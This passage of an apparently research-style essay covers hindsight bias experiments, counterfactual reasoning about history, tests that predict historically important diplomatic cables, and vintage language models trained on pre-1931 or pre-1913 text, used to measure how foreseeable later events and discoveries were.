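Pure chance produces about as many duplicates as Merton found, although nothing in the model makes any discovery inevitable and more than a third of the apples stay on the tree. Inevitability would be a better description if people kept reaching. Another 1,000 hands would cut the number of untouched apples to about 135, so most of the discoveries missed at first would be made later.

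The model could also greatly overestimate how much people have found. If the tree had 10,000 more apples in awkward places, each attracting an average of only 0.01 hands, about 9,900 of them would stay on the tree, and we should expect fewer than one to attract two or more hands. Merton's figures would barely change. We can therefore learn from a count of duplicates that some inventions were easy to find, but almost nothing about how many other useful ones were hard to find.

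### What the surviving records leave out

Successful inventions leave patents, factories and museums, while an abandoned project may leave only a file that its owners keep secret or throw away. Maas therefore considers his list an undercount. He adds that even in known cases, when a government gives up a powerful technology because of its risks, observers later wrongly assume that it would never have worked.

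Nuclear weapons show how much leaving out abandoned programmes can distort a base rate. Ten countries have built the weapons, but Maas counts between 31 and 38 programmes that states began or considered, most of which they abandoned. With all of these in the reference class, the success rate is between 26% and 32%. Counting only the ten successes would suggest that every state that wants the bomb gets it. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but far fewer did.

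The correction can go too far. People who search for examples of restraint will find them, and will tend to include projects that would have failed anyway. Nobody knows how many technologies people seriously considered over the period covered by the 160 cases on Maas's longer list, so the list shows that restraint happens but not how often. The total is better known for nuclear weapons programmes, because intelligence agencies and historians have looked hard for every one of them.

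Neville Morley (2017), in *Counterfactualism and Anticipation*, doubts that counterfactuals can do much for forecasters. He thinks their main purpose is to expose the limits of forecasting and the biases in how people think about the future. He is right about long alternative histories, which become less probable with every step. But forecasters already rely on counterfactuals whenever they draw a lesson from the past. Nolan's example is the financial crisis of 2008, when American officials acted partly on the belief that more government spending would have softened the Great Depression. They had to rely on a counterfactual because there was only one Depression and one President Hoover to observe.

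## Experiments on how people judge what could have happened

People who judge historical counterfactuals already know what happened, so they are susceptible to hindsight bias. Experts with a strong theory are especially quick to dismiss alternative outcomes. But when researchers describe the alternatives one by one, experts often overestimate their probability. Some historians and psychologists now propose testing historical judgement more directly by asking historians to predict what unopened files contain.

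### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

*Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975) describes the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff gave students a 150-word account of the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The account included reasons to expect either side to win. For example, the Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were fighting in mountains that suited their raids.

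One group read only this account. Four other groups read it with an added final sentence that reported one of four possible outcomes as the true one. Each of these groups received a different outcome, so three received false information. Everyone then estimated the probability of each of the four outcomes based on the account. The table gives the average estimates from one version of the experiment, with 20 students in each group.

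| Outcome | Students told no outcome | Students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The figures in the right-hand column add up to 171%, although all four groups had read the same account of the war. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, reporting an outcome raised the probability people gave it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The odds roughly doubled on average, which would raise a probability of 25% to about 40%.

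Students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. Those who believed the British had won rated the relevance of British officers having learned caution only after some defeats at an average of 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

These shifts are not necessarily mistakes, because the result of a war is evidence about how such wars tend to go. Someone with no idea which of four outcomes to expect might start at 25% for each. After one observation, Laplace's rule of succession, extended to four outcomes, gives the observed one a probability of 2/5, or 40%, which doubles its odds.

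Fischhoff saw this difficulty and asked another 80 students to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher, on average, than those of students who really hadn't known it. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere had answered without knowing the outcome. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who did not. The students did not realise how much knowing the outcome had changed their beliefs.

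Fischhoff and Beyth found a similar error in people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Weeks or months later, when people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they really had. Many events they had rated as very unlikely did happen, but they remembered almost none of these surprises.

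### How well the findings have held up

*Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021), the best replication so far, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people. Knowing the outcome raised estimates of its probability by an average of 0.60 standard deviations. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the average person who knew the outcome gave it a higher probability than about 73% of those who did not.

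Other attempts to replicate the result have failed. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect estimate of only 0.12 standard deviations. A 2024 replication by Pinto also failed, but both projects looked for links with depressive symptoms and may not be fully independent. However, Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The bias is therefore probably real, but smaller than in the Gurkha table, and it may not appear in every population.

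People can also partly correct for hindsight bias. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports an experiment in which participants who knew the outcome gave it an average probability of 59%. When the researchers then asked them what they would have estimated beforehand, the average fell to 49%, a drop about as large as the usual bias. Fischhoff's students made only one estimate each, so they never had to think about how the two questions differed.

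Misremembering a forecast also differs from believing that the outcome was inevitable. Participants in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable after it happened than before. The belief in inevitability matters more here because it concerns what could have happened. It also seems to depend more on the situation than misremembering does.

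### From hindsight to overconfident forecasts

Hindsight bias makes unrealised possibilities look less likely than they were, so the recorded past looks like a better guide to the future than it is. Suppose ten independent turning points in a country's history each had a 50% chance of going the way it did, so that the whole sequence had a probability of about one in a thousand. If hindsight doubles the odds at every turning point, from 1:1 to 2:1, each result appears to have had a 67% chance, and the whole sequence looks about 18 times as likely as it really was. A forecaster may then mistake a run of accidents for a pattern that will continue.

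Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, tested whether hindsight affects predictions as well as views of the past. They described scientific experiments to two groups. One group learned the result of a first trial, while the other only imagined that the trial had come out that way. Both groups then estimated how likely further trials were to give the same result. The group that had learned the result gave higher estimates. Ordinary learning cannot explain this difference, because both groups had the same result to reason from. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 608 people and found a difference of 0.40 standard deviations.

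Hindsight bias also makes it harder to learn from failed forecasts. A forecaster who gave an event a 20% chance has some reason to re-examine her assumptions when it happens, but less reason if she remembers saying 40%. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff warns that people who find the past unsurprising may face many surprises in the future. He reports that warning people about the bias has no noticeable effect, though having them reconstruct how things looked at the time might help.

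Professional historians may be no less prone to misjudging the past than students. In *Bound to Happen*, Mukharji and Zeckhauser (2019) argue that historians tend to treat a plausible explanation as a probable one, and so understate how uncertain the past was. They call this explanation bias. Gilman sees a related mistake in assuming that we can extrapolate the future because we can explain the past. His main example is modernisation theory, which dominated American social science in the 1950s and 1960s. Its supporters identified forces that they thought had made Western countries modern, and expected the same forces to bring the rest of the world to the same political and economic system. They underestimated how much the Western result depended on accidents and choices.

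### Experts who explain away close calls

Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied professional observers of world politics. Many of them had theories to defend, unlike Fischhoff's students, who had no theory of Himalayan warfare. A covering law is a general rule that explains a particular event. One such rule is that fear of retaliation keeps nuclear powers from going to war with each other.

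Experts who were strongly committed to a covering law were more likely to reject close-call counterfactuals, which are claims that history nearly took a very different course. Experts with a high need for closure, who like definite answers and dislike ambiguity, were also more likely to reject them.

It can be reasonable to reject a claim that something almost happened. If nuclear deterrence works as well as its supporters believe, a nuclear war in 1962 was unlikely. But the reasoning becomes circular if an expert cites the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis as evidence for deterrence, and then cites deterrence as proof that the crisis had to end peacefully.

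### Inevitability and impossibility curves

Tetlock and Lebow asked experts about the Cuban missile crisis in two ways that should give matching answers. For the inevitability curve, experts named the day by which some peaceful ending had become certain, then worked back to the start of the crisis, estimating the probability of peace on each earlier day. For the impossibility curve, they named the day by which all more violent endings had become impossible, then worked back in the same way, estimating the probability of violence.

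The inevitability curve rises to 100% as the crisis goes on, and the impossibility curve falls to zero. On any day, the two probabilities should add up to 100%, so an expert who gives peace a 70% chance should give violence a 30% chance.

In the first experiment, separate groups judged the probabilities of peace and war, and their answers added up to more than 100%. For example, one group might put peace at 80% while the other put war at 30%. This is probably because people think mainly of reasons for whichever outcome they are asked about. Using separate groups matters because an expert who answers both questions together can notice the conflict and adjust one of the figures.

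The experiment shows that the experts' judgements, taken together, were inconsistent, and that the wording of a question can change how contingent an event appears. It does not show whether the crisis came close to war, which has to be judged from archival evidence.

### How detail adds probability

In a second experiment, Tetlock and Lebow had some of the experts consider the violent endings in detail instead of as a single category. Psychologists call this unpacking. The endings differed in, for example, whether the fighting spread beyond the Caribbean and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. Unpacking them raised the total probability that experts gave to violence.

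The table shows how this can happen, using invented figures for one expert.

| Ending | Violence judged as a whole | Violence judged in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | 70% | 70% |
| Fighting only around Cuba | | 20% |
| Wider fighting without nuclear weapons | | 15% |
| Use of nuclear weapons | | 10% |
| All violent endings | 30% | 45% |
| Total | 100% | 115% |

None of the three figures for violence looks absurd by itself, but the expert judged each one separately, without lowering the others or the figure for peace to make room for it. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation called support theory. In this theory, people judge how likely a description is by how much evidence comes to mind for it, and a detailed description brings more to mind than a general one. People are also reluctant to give very small probabilities to events they can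 picture. An expert who gives at least 5% to every ending someone describes will reach a total of at least 100% after 20 endings, however far-fetched they are.

Dividing every figure by the total makes the figures add up to 100%. In the example, peace becomes 70/115, or 61%, and violence becomes 39%. But this does not show that 39% is right. If the researchers had split violence into six endings instead of three, the expert's total for violence might have been higher, which would also have raised the rescaled figure.

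Working through the alternatives also weakened the influence of experts' theories on their answers. When Tetlock and Lebow encouraged experts to imagine what would follow from a particular what-if scenario, many surprised themselves.

### The rise of the West

The missile crisis lasted 13 days, and its participants left unusually full records. Tetlock and Lebow also asked experts about the rise of the West to world dominance, which took centuries. The experts again judged when the outcome had become inevitable and when all the alternatives had become impossible. Unpacking the alternatives into specific ones, such as a world dominated by another civilisation or by none, again led experts to give them more total probability than when they judged "any alternative" as a single category.

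The true probability is much harder to estimate for the rise of the West than for the missile crisis. An expert can compare the crisis with other crises, but the West rose only once, and the reasons are still disputed. Its rise might have become inevitable in the Middle Ages or only in the nineteenth century, depending on which explanation one accepts. The industrial revolution, one of the two precedents in the definition of transformative AI, was part of the same history. Hindsight may lead a forecaster to treat industrialisation as inevitable, and reading several detailed stories about how it could have failed may make failure seem more probable than it was, through an unpacking effect.

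Experts thus consider too few alternatives when they explain a known outcome, but assign too much probability to too many alternatives when they imagine them in detail. Tetlock and Lebow found that the risk of this second error grew as experts put more effort into imagining other worlds. Open-minded experts seem especially prone to it. Tetlock and Lebow conclude that good judgement means asking both why the actual outcome happened and how it could have been different, then adjusting the answers until they are consistent.

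It also matters who comes up with the alternatives. Tetlock and Lebow supplied them. According to *Twisted pair* (Roese, 2004), people who struggle to think of their own may take the difficulty as a sign that there were none, and so become more convinced that the outcome was inevitable. Telling forecasters to think of as many other outcomes as possible could therefore strengthen hindsight bias, while giving them a long list could produce the opposite error.

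The same applies to forecasts. A report that describes ten ways a new technology could cause a disaster may raise its readers' estimate of the risk even if it contains no new evidence. That increase is not always a mistake, since some readers may have overlooked a serious danger until they read the list. But a reader whose estimate has risen should ask whether she has learned something or only finds the disaster easier to imagine.

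### Testing historians on evidence that surfaces later

Adding up experts' probabilities can show that they are inconsistent, but not which of them is right, because nobody knows the true chance of war in October 1962. For some other historical questions, the answer may be in a closed file. In *Predicting the Past* (2025), Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, including Tetlock, propose using such files to test historians. They define a retrodiction as a prediction about what happened in the past, made before the evidence is available. Because historians commit to an answer before seeing the file, hindsight cannot alter what they claim to have expected.

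Historians already make guesses about what later research will show, often without saying so. For example, one concluded that the dispute over Britain's First World War debts to the United States had in effect ended by 1940, as Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt became close. Later research in British and American archives showed that the debts, which Britain has still not paid, remained a source of diplomatic tension for decades. In 2000 the political scientists Randall Schweller and William Wohlforth made their guesses explicit when they argued about why the Soviet Union had retreated from its global commitments at the end of the Cold War, listing what they expected further archival releases to show.

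Gill and colleagues suggest four ways to do this more often:

- Historians can end an article with specific predictions, and say how confident they are in each.
- They can publish predictions before they visit an archive or conduct interviews, as researchers in other fields register their hypotheses before an experiment.
- They can look for guesses in older books and check them against evidence that has appeared since.
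- They can hold tournaments, in which organisers describe the background to recently released documents and participants predict what the documents say.

Newly opened archives provide plenty of material for checking historians' guesses. The British National Archives, for instance, keep many government documents closed for 20 years, so historians often know that a file exists before anyone outside government can read it. The opening of the Soviet archives in the 1990s made it possible to check decades of guesses at once. The Marxist historian Eric Hobsbawm thought that much of the earlier writing on the Soviet Union would have to be "junked". Gill and colleagues would rather score that writing to find out which kinds of historian guessed well. They particularly want to know whether historians who rely on one grand theory do worse than those who combine several ideas.

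Tournaments would be the most informative of these methods because they can include many questions. Suppose a historian makes ten retrodictions with 70% confidence in each and gets only five right. A perfectly calibrated historian would do that badly or worse about 15% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence of overconfidence. If the historian made 100 such retrodictions and got only 50 right, the evidence would be much stronger, because a calibrated historian would do that badly or worse less than once in 10,000 attempts.

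Some critics say history is too particular for lessons from one case to apply to another. Gill and colleagues reply that nobody knows whether this is true, and that testing retrodictions is a way to find out. Their reply is fair, but they have proposed tournaments and not yet reported results from one. They do not expect historians to be very accurate, because experts have a poor record of forecasting the future.

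The method also has practical limits. Some files no longer exist, and some decisions left no record. Governments tend to hold back their most sensitive papers the longest, so the questions historians can test may be easier or less important than the ones they cannot. Many guesses in older books are so vague that almost any document would seem to confirm them.

A more basic limitation is that retrodictions are about what did happen, so a historian who is good at guessing the contents of a file may be poor at judging what would have followed from a different decision. Archives can still test the assumptions behind a counterfactual, as Soviet documents did for Lebow's scenario of an American invasion of Cuba. Before the archive released Moscow's order not to use nuclear missiles without its approval, a historian could have predicted the order, and others could have scored the prediction.

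## Tests that use only what was known at the time

The surest way to keep hindsight out of a test is to give a person or a computer model only the record up to some date, then measure how well the answers anticipate what came later. Researchers have done this with nearly two million diplomatic cables and with language models trained only on old text. In the cable study, a trained model did far better than chance at picking out the documents that historians later valued, but it missed most of them. The language models are still too small, and their training text too impure, for researchers to learn much from them about how predictable the twentieth century was.

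### Danto's ideal chronicler

In 1965 the philosopher Arthur Danto imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything that has happened up to the present moment. In 1618 the chronicler could record that Protestant nobles had thrown two imperial governors out of a window in Prague, but not that the Thirty Years War had begun, because that description depends on the peace signed in 1648. Danto concluded that nobody can know an event's historical significance at the time, because historians judge it by what followed.

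Popper argued that people cannot foresee future discoveries. Danto's claim covers events of every kind, but it has a similar gap, because a chronicler with good forecasts could have guessed in 1618 that a long war was starting. Some events, such as the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall, looked important at once and still do. How often people can recognise a historic event when it happens is therefore an empirical question.

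### Two million diplomatic cables

Risi, Sharma and three colleagues, including Duncan Watts of the Music Lab experiment, measured it in *Predicting history* (2019) using 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies exchanged between 1973 and 1979. Most were routine messages about matters such as travel schedules and embassy receptions. Decades later, the department's historians compiled the official documentary record of American foreign policy for those years and included 1,723 of the cables, about one in 1,100.

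Officials at the time did not rate cables for posterity, so the researchers built a rating from 22 markings that officials had attached to the cables. The markings showed, for example, how secret a cable was and whether it needed the attention of the president or the secretary of state. Two historians who knew the period chose how much each marking should count.

Three measures show how well such a rating works. Precision is the share of flagged cables that the historians later selected. Recall is the share of selected cables that the rating flagged. Flagging every cable gives perfect recall but very low precision, so researchers combine the two in the F1 score:

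F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a sample with equal numbers of selected and unselected cables, the officials' markings scored 0.86, compared with 0.67 for flagging every cable. The markings' score fell to 0.33 with 50 unselected cables for each selected one, and to 0.05 on the full set.

Precision falls mostly because important cables are so rare. Suppose a rating flags 86% of important cables and 14% of unimportant ones. In a balanced sample, 86% of the flagged cables are important. With 1,132 unimportant cables for each important one, the rating raises about 184 false alarms for every important cable it finds, so its precision drops to about half of one per cent. A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but makes the rating miss more of the important cables. Anyone who tries to spot historic events in the daily news has the same problem, because nearly everything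 that happens is soon forgotten.

The researchers then built a machine learning model as a rough version of Danto's chronicler. The model used the text of each cable as well as the markings. They trained it on the cables from 1973 to 1978 and tested it on 321,654 cables from 1979, of which the historians had selected 168. The table compares the two methods on the 1979 cables.

| | Officials' markings | Trained model |
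|---|---|---|
| Cables flagged | 770 | 200 |
| Flagged and later selected | 17 | 27 |
| Flagged but not selected | 753 | 173 |
| Selected but missed | 151 | 141 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Recall | 10.1% | 16.1% |
| F1 score | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The trained model's F1 score was about four times as high. Finding 27 of the 168 cables the historians wanted is impressive, since 200 cables picked at random would probably have included none of them, but the model still missed 84%.

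Most errors in the officials' markings were false alarms. Nearly all the cables that ranked highest by these markings but that historians passed over were secret, and many were marked urgent. The trained model's rankings depended more on subject matter. It ranked a cable headed "Passing the Torch: Saddam Is Solidly In Charge" in the top 0.03%, although officials had not marked it urgent.

One of the cables the model ranked lowest was part of a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. Officials had filed it as an administrative matter, and the historians selected nothing else like it from those years. It became significant because the gay rights movement later changed what historians look for. Danto had this kind of case in mind. To flag the cable in 1979, a forecaster would have had to predict a change in values as well as events.

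### Whether historians' choices measure importance

The historians' selection is an imperfect measure of importance. They had limited space and could not have read all two million cables, so they often chose one cable to represent many on the same subject. Of the model's 173 false alarms, 83 concerned the same subjects as cables it had correctly flagged. Counting those 83 as correct raises precision to 55% and the F1 score to about 0.25. Recall stays at 16%, so the correction does not address the subjects that the model overlooked.

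Other historians might also have chosen differently. If a second team agreed with only half of the first team's choices, even a model that predicted the second team's choices perfectly would score about 0.5 against the first team's list. Risi, Sharma and their colleagues raise the question of how far scholars agree, but nobody has measured this for these cables, so we can't say how much of the model's poor score is due to an unpredictable future and how much to the tastes of a few editors.

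Other features of the test made it easier than real foresight. The historians may have used markings such as "secret" to decide which cables to read, so the markings may partly predict which cables they read rather than which were important. The model was also trained on the historians' choices for 1973 to 1978, which were made decades later and so were unavailable to anyone in 1979. Even with this help, the model did badly on the full set. This supports Danto's view that significance is hard to see at the time, but not his stronger claim that seeing it is impossible.

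### Warning signs before two surprises

Forecasters may care more about whether trouble is coming than about which cables historians will quote. In *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026) used the same archive to test the common belief that warning signs always precede a disaster and analysts miss them. They chose two events that surprised the US government in 1979, the Iranian Revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

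For each country, they used a language model to turn each cable into 1,024 numbers representing its meaning, so that cables about similar things had similar numbers. They then counted the cables that differed sharply from others sent around the same time, which might be isolated warnings. They also looked for months when the general content of the cables shifted, which might reveal a pattern that no single cable did. If the common belief were right, both unusual cables and shifts in content should have been more frequent before the two crises than in the quiet years of the mid-1970s, but they were not consistently more frequent.

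Unusual wording is only a rough stand-in for a warning. On 9 November 1978 the American ambassador in Tehran sent a telegram called "Thinking the Unthinkable", which discussed what might follow if the Shah fell. One such message can matter more than a hundred oddly worded ones about trade. Kern and colleagues could have labelled the cables that were true warnings and checked how many their method found. They decided against it because they knew how both crises ended and would have been choosing the warnings with hindsight. Their result therefore counts against the idea that the files were full of obvious signs, but it doesn't show that the crises were unforeseeable.

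### Language models that stop at a date

A modern language model could interpret the cables far better than the methods of 2019 could, but its training data also covers the Iranian Revolution. Telling it to ignore the outcome is unlikely to work much better than it did with Fischhoff's students. The alternative is a vintage language model, which is trained only on text written before a chosen date and so should contain no information about what happened later.

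Talkie was the largest such model that its makers, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, knew of in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. They trained it on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

To see how well Talkie anticipated the future, Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times feature "On This Day". The events ran from the 1840s to the 2010s, on both sides of the cut-off. The researchers measured how surprising each description was to the model and averaged the results by decade. Surprise rose after 1930, most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

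### Measuring surprise in bits per byte

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. If the piece that comes next had a probability of *p*, its surprise is −log₂ *p* bits. A piece with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of one bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 has a surprise of three. Researchers add up the bits for a whole description and divide by its length in bytes. In plain English text a letter is one byte, so the result is roughly the surprise per letter. Dividing by bytes lets researchers compare descriptions of different lengths, and models that split words into different fragments.

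In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to several vintage models, including their own TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion parameters and a cut-off of 1913. They tested the models on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the eighteenth to twenty-first centuries. The table gives the average bits per byte for events before and after each model's cut-off, and the ratio of the two.

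| Model | Cut-off | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.671 | 2.254 | 1.35 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| Talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3.1 (modern) | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

For a description 100 letters long, Talkie's figures correspond to about 114 bits before the cut-off and 160 after it. Each extra bit halves the probability, so a typical later description was about a hundred trillion times less probable under Talkie than an earlier one of the same length.

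A low ratio does not show foresight, because a model can also get one by predicting the past poorly. TimeCapsuleLLM, a small model, has the lowest ratio because it predicted descriptions of past events almost as poorly as those of later ones. When Luo and colleagues asked it about events before its cut-off, it could not correctly date and describe any of them. TypewriterLM and Talkie were equally good at predicting descriptions of later events, and their ratios differ only because Talkie was better at predicting descriptions of past ones.

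The modern model's surprise stays nearly flat across three centuries, as expected, since its training data covers nearly all of the events. But for events after its 2023 cut-off, its ratio is as high as Talkie's is for almost a century of events after Talkie's cut-off. This may be a fluke, because only 38 events fell after the modern model's cut-off. If it isn't, most of the rise in surprise comes as soon as events pass a model's cut-off, and little of it comes from the world becoming less familiar with each decade.

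### Unfamiliar words and unforeseen events

Surprise can rise for reasons unrelated to whether an event was foreseeable. A model trained on text from before 1931 will assign a low probability to any sentence about television or a satellite launch because of its words. Luo and colleagues also included the year in the text they scored. Books printed before 1914 seldom mention 1987, so including that year raises surprise regardless of the event described.

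Words also change their meaning. Duderstadt and Helm (2026), in *A Model of the Language Process*, trained a model on dated American English from 1990 to 2019 and found that "cell" was at first associated with words like "tissue" and "cage", and later with words for telephones. Their work on language and time inspired the surprise test that Levine and colleagues ran on Talkie.

Duderstadt and Helm also found a way to correct for this kind of distortion. When their model completed a sentence about a speech by the president, it ranked Obama first in every year, probably because the text behind it was mostly recent. They then gave four plausible names equal starting weight. For each name, they compared the probability the model assigned to a given year when the sentence included the name and when the name was left blank. With this correction, each president ranked first during his own term.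 The method can separate a word's general popularity from its connection with a date, but nobody has yet reported using it to correct the surprise scores of vintage models.

A test's prose style can affect a model's score even when the subject doesn't change. Luo and colleagues took a standard test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and kept only scenes about timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing. Limiting the subjects hardly changed TypewriterLM's accuracy. Rewriting the scenes in nineteenth-century prose raised it from 36% to 40%, but lowered the accuracy of a modern model, Qwen3-4B, from 66% to 54%.

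A better test of foresight would offer a choice of outcomes described in equally familiar words. For example, researchers could ask a model with a 1913 cut-off whether the German emperor or the British king was more likely to lose his throne by 1920. An old-fashioned reader would understand both options, so a difference between their probabilities would reflect expectations about events. With several hundred such questions, researchers could check the model's calibration and compare it with a simple base rate, as Lee and colleagues did with their simulated games. The existing surprise scores show that something changed after each cut-off, but not how much of the change a well-informed person of the time could have foreseen.

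### Leaks and small models

If text from after the cut-off gets into a vintage model's training data, the model can make the future look more predictable than it was. An early version of Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-parameter version could give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered out anachronistic documents with software, but modern introductions and footnotes are hard to detect, as are wrong dates in library catalogues.

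TypewriterLM gave 1918 as the founding year of Czechoslovakia, and an earlier version described the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced these leaks to two likely sources, a series on American mineral resources and the journal of the House of Representatives. Library records dated both by the year they began, 1882 and 1789, so volumes published long after 1913 passed the date filter.

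To look for further leaks, the researchers asked the models about 1,744 events. One version of TypewriterLM correctly dated and described 6.2% of the events before its cut-off and 0.1% of those after it. The second figure is small, but the model also rarely recalls events that its training text was meant to include. If it recalls leaked events as often as legitimate ones, its training text covers between 1% and 2% of the later events. The true share could be higher, because a famous event from before 1913 appears in many of the books and a leaked one may appear in only one.

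A model's small size distorts the results in the opposite direction, because a weak model may fail to anticipate an event that newspaper editors of 1930 expected. Old text is limited, and software has to transcribe it from scanned pages, which introduces errors. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary scans of old text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on versions typed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

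Training on old text does give a model a better sense of the period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions about English-language writing between 1831 and 1930. When the models had to choose the missing words of a passage from a set of options, Talkie was right 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for an otherwise identical model trained on modern web pages. But when the models had to write their own answers, the vintage models could not compete with large commercial ones. To forecast the 1930s well, a model would need both Talkie's lack of information about later events and a commercial model's ability to reason.

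Larger vintage models should help. Levine and colleagues announced in April 2026 that they were training one at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and hoped to release it that summer. They also estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

### Attempts to rediscover modern physics

Researchers can also use vintage models to test whether a discovery was already implicit in what people knew. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. He regards this as a test for artificial general intelligence, but the result would also be evidence about how close physics already was to the theory.

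Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something similar with a model called Machina Mirabilis, trained on text from before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes the results. Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a man in a lift that led Einstein towards general relativity, hoping it would produce quantum theory and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. One answer described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Most of the time the model failed, producing plausible phrases from old physics books without connecting them to the observations.

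The remark about pulses is weak evidence of discovery. A reader who knows about photons will notice the one answer that resembles them and pass over the rest, which is hindsight bias again. Isaac Newton had also argued that light consists of particles, so old books already contained the idea of light in separate pieces. A stricter test would fix the standard of success beforehand and count every attempt. In a test on the photoelectric effect, for instance, the model might have to work out that each electron's energy depends on the light's colour and not its brightness.

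Hints also make a test easier. Einstein came up with the man in the lift himself, and choosing to think about him was a large part of the achievement. Hassabis's cut-off of 1911 raises the same difficulty, because by the end of that year Einstein had already published the principle behind the thought experiment and predicted that gravity bends light. Those papers would give a model a large head start, so a cut-off of 1905 or 1906 would be a much harder test.

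In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind doubts that today's language models could have arrived at general relativity on their own. He divides discovery into three kinds of reasoning. Induction draws a general rule from many observations, deduction works out what follows from a rule, and abduction proposes a new explanation. He thinks a modern model could plausibly deduce general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. But there were too few relevant observations to reach those assumptions by induction, and he argues that language models lack the means to reach them by abduction.

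His historical point is sound. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, by 43 seconds of arc per century, but a single anomaly fits many possible theories. His claim about machines is less secure, because it concerns a kind of system that is changing quickly. In May 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. 张 reports that the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance, although the AI did it by combining ideas already in the mathematical literature. The case is also free of hindsight, since nobody knew the answer beforehand. It shows that at least some discoveries could have been made from existing knowledge decades before anyone made them.

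### What success or failure would show

If a vintage model derived general relativity without leaks or hints, it would show that the theory could be reached from the written record, without Einstein's mind or experiences. Like simultaneous inventions, this would be evidence of convergence, but tests of this kind can also cover discoveries that only one person made. The result would not show that physicists would have found the theory soon, because a computer can work through a whole library and try thousands of ideas, while people can miss even published work. Biologists overlooked Mendel's laws for decades after he published them.

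Failure is harder to interpret, because a model can fail to find something that is implicit in its data. Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, so the law was implicit in the data. The model learned to make predictions, but when the researchers examined it for the law behind them, they found a different and wrong law for each system.

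Researchers could learn more from a model's failures by also testing it on easier discoveries. Mendel's laws would be a good choice, because their independent rediscovery shows that a competent biologist could find them. If a model trained on text from before 1866 can't find them either, its failure to find relativity is weak evidence of how hard relativity was to discover. If it finds them and a dozen other discoveries that several people made independently, but never general relativity, then Einstein's theory probably depended on something rarer.

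A model might also come up with a reasonable theory that physicists later rejected. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that was simpler than Einstein's and agreed with special relativity. It did not explain the orbit of Mercury, but some astronomers thought unseen matter near the sun might do so. Researchers could run a 1911 model thousands of times and count how often it arrives at Einstein's theory, Nordström's, or one that nobody has thought of. The counts would describe the model's guesses, not physicists' choices, but they would give a rough idea of which other theories physicists could have developed. Researchers could not use them to estimate how long a rival theory could have lasted. Nordström's theory predicted that gravity does not bend light, and astronomers who photographed the stars around the sun during the eclipse of 1919 found that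 it does.

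## How well historical analogies predict

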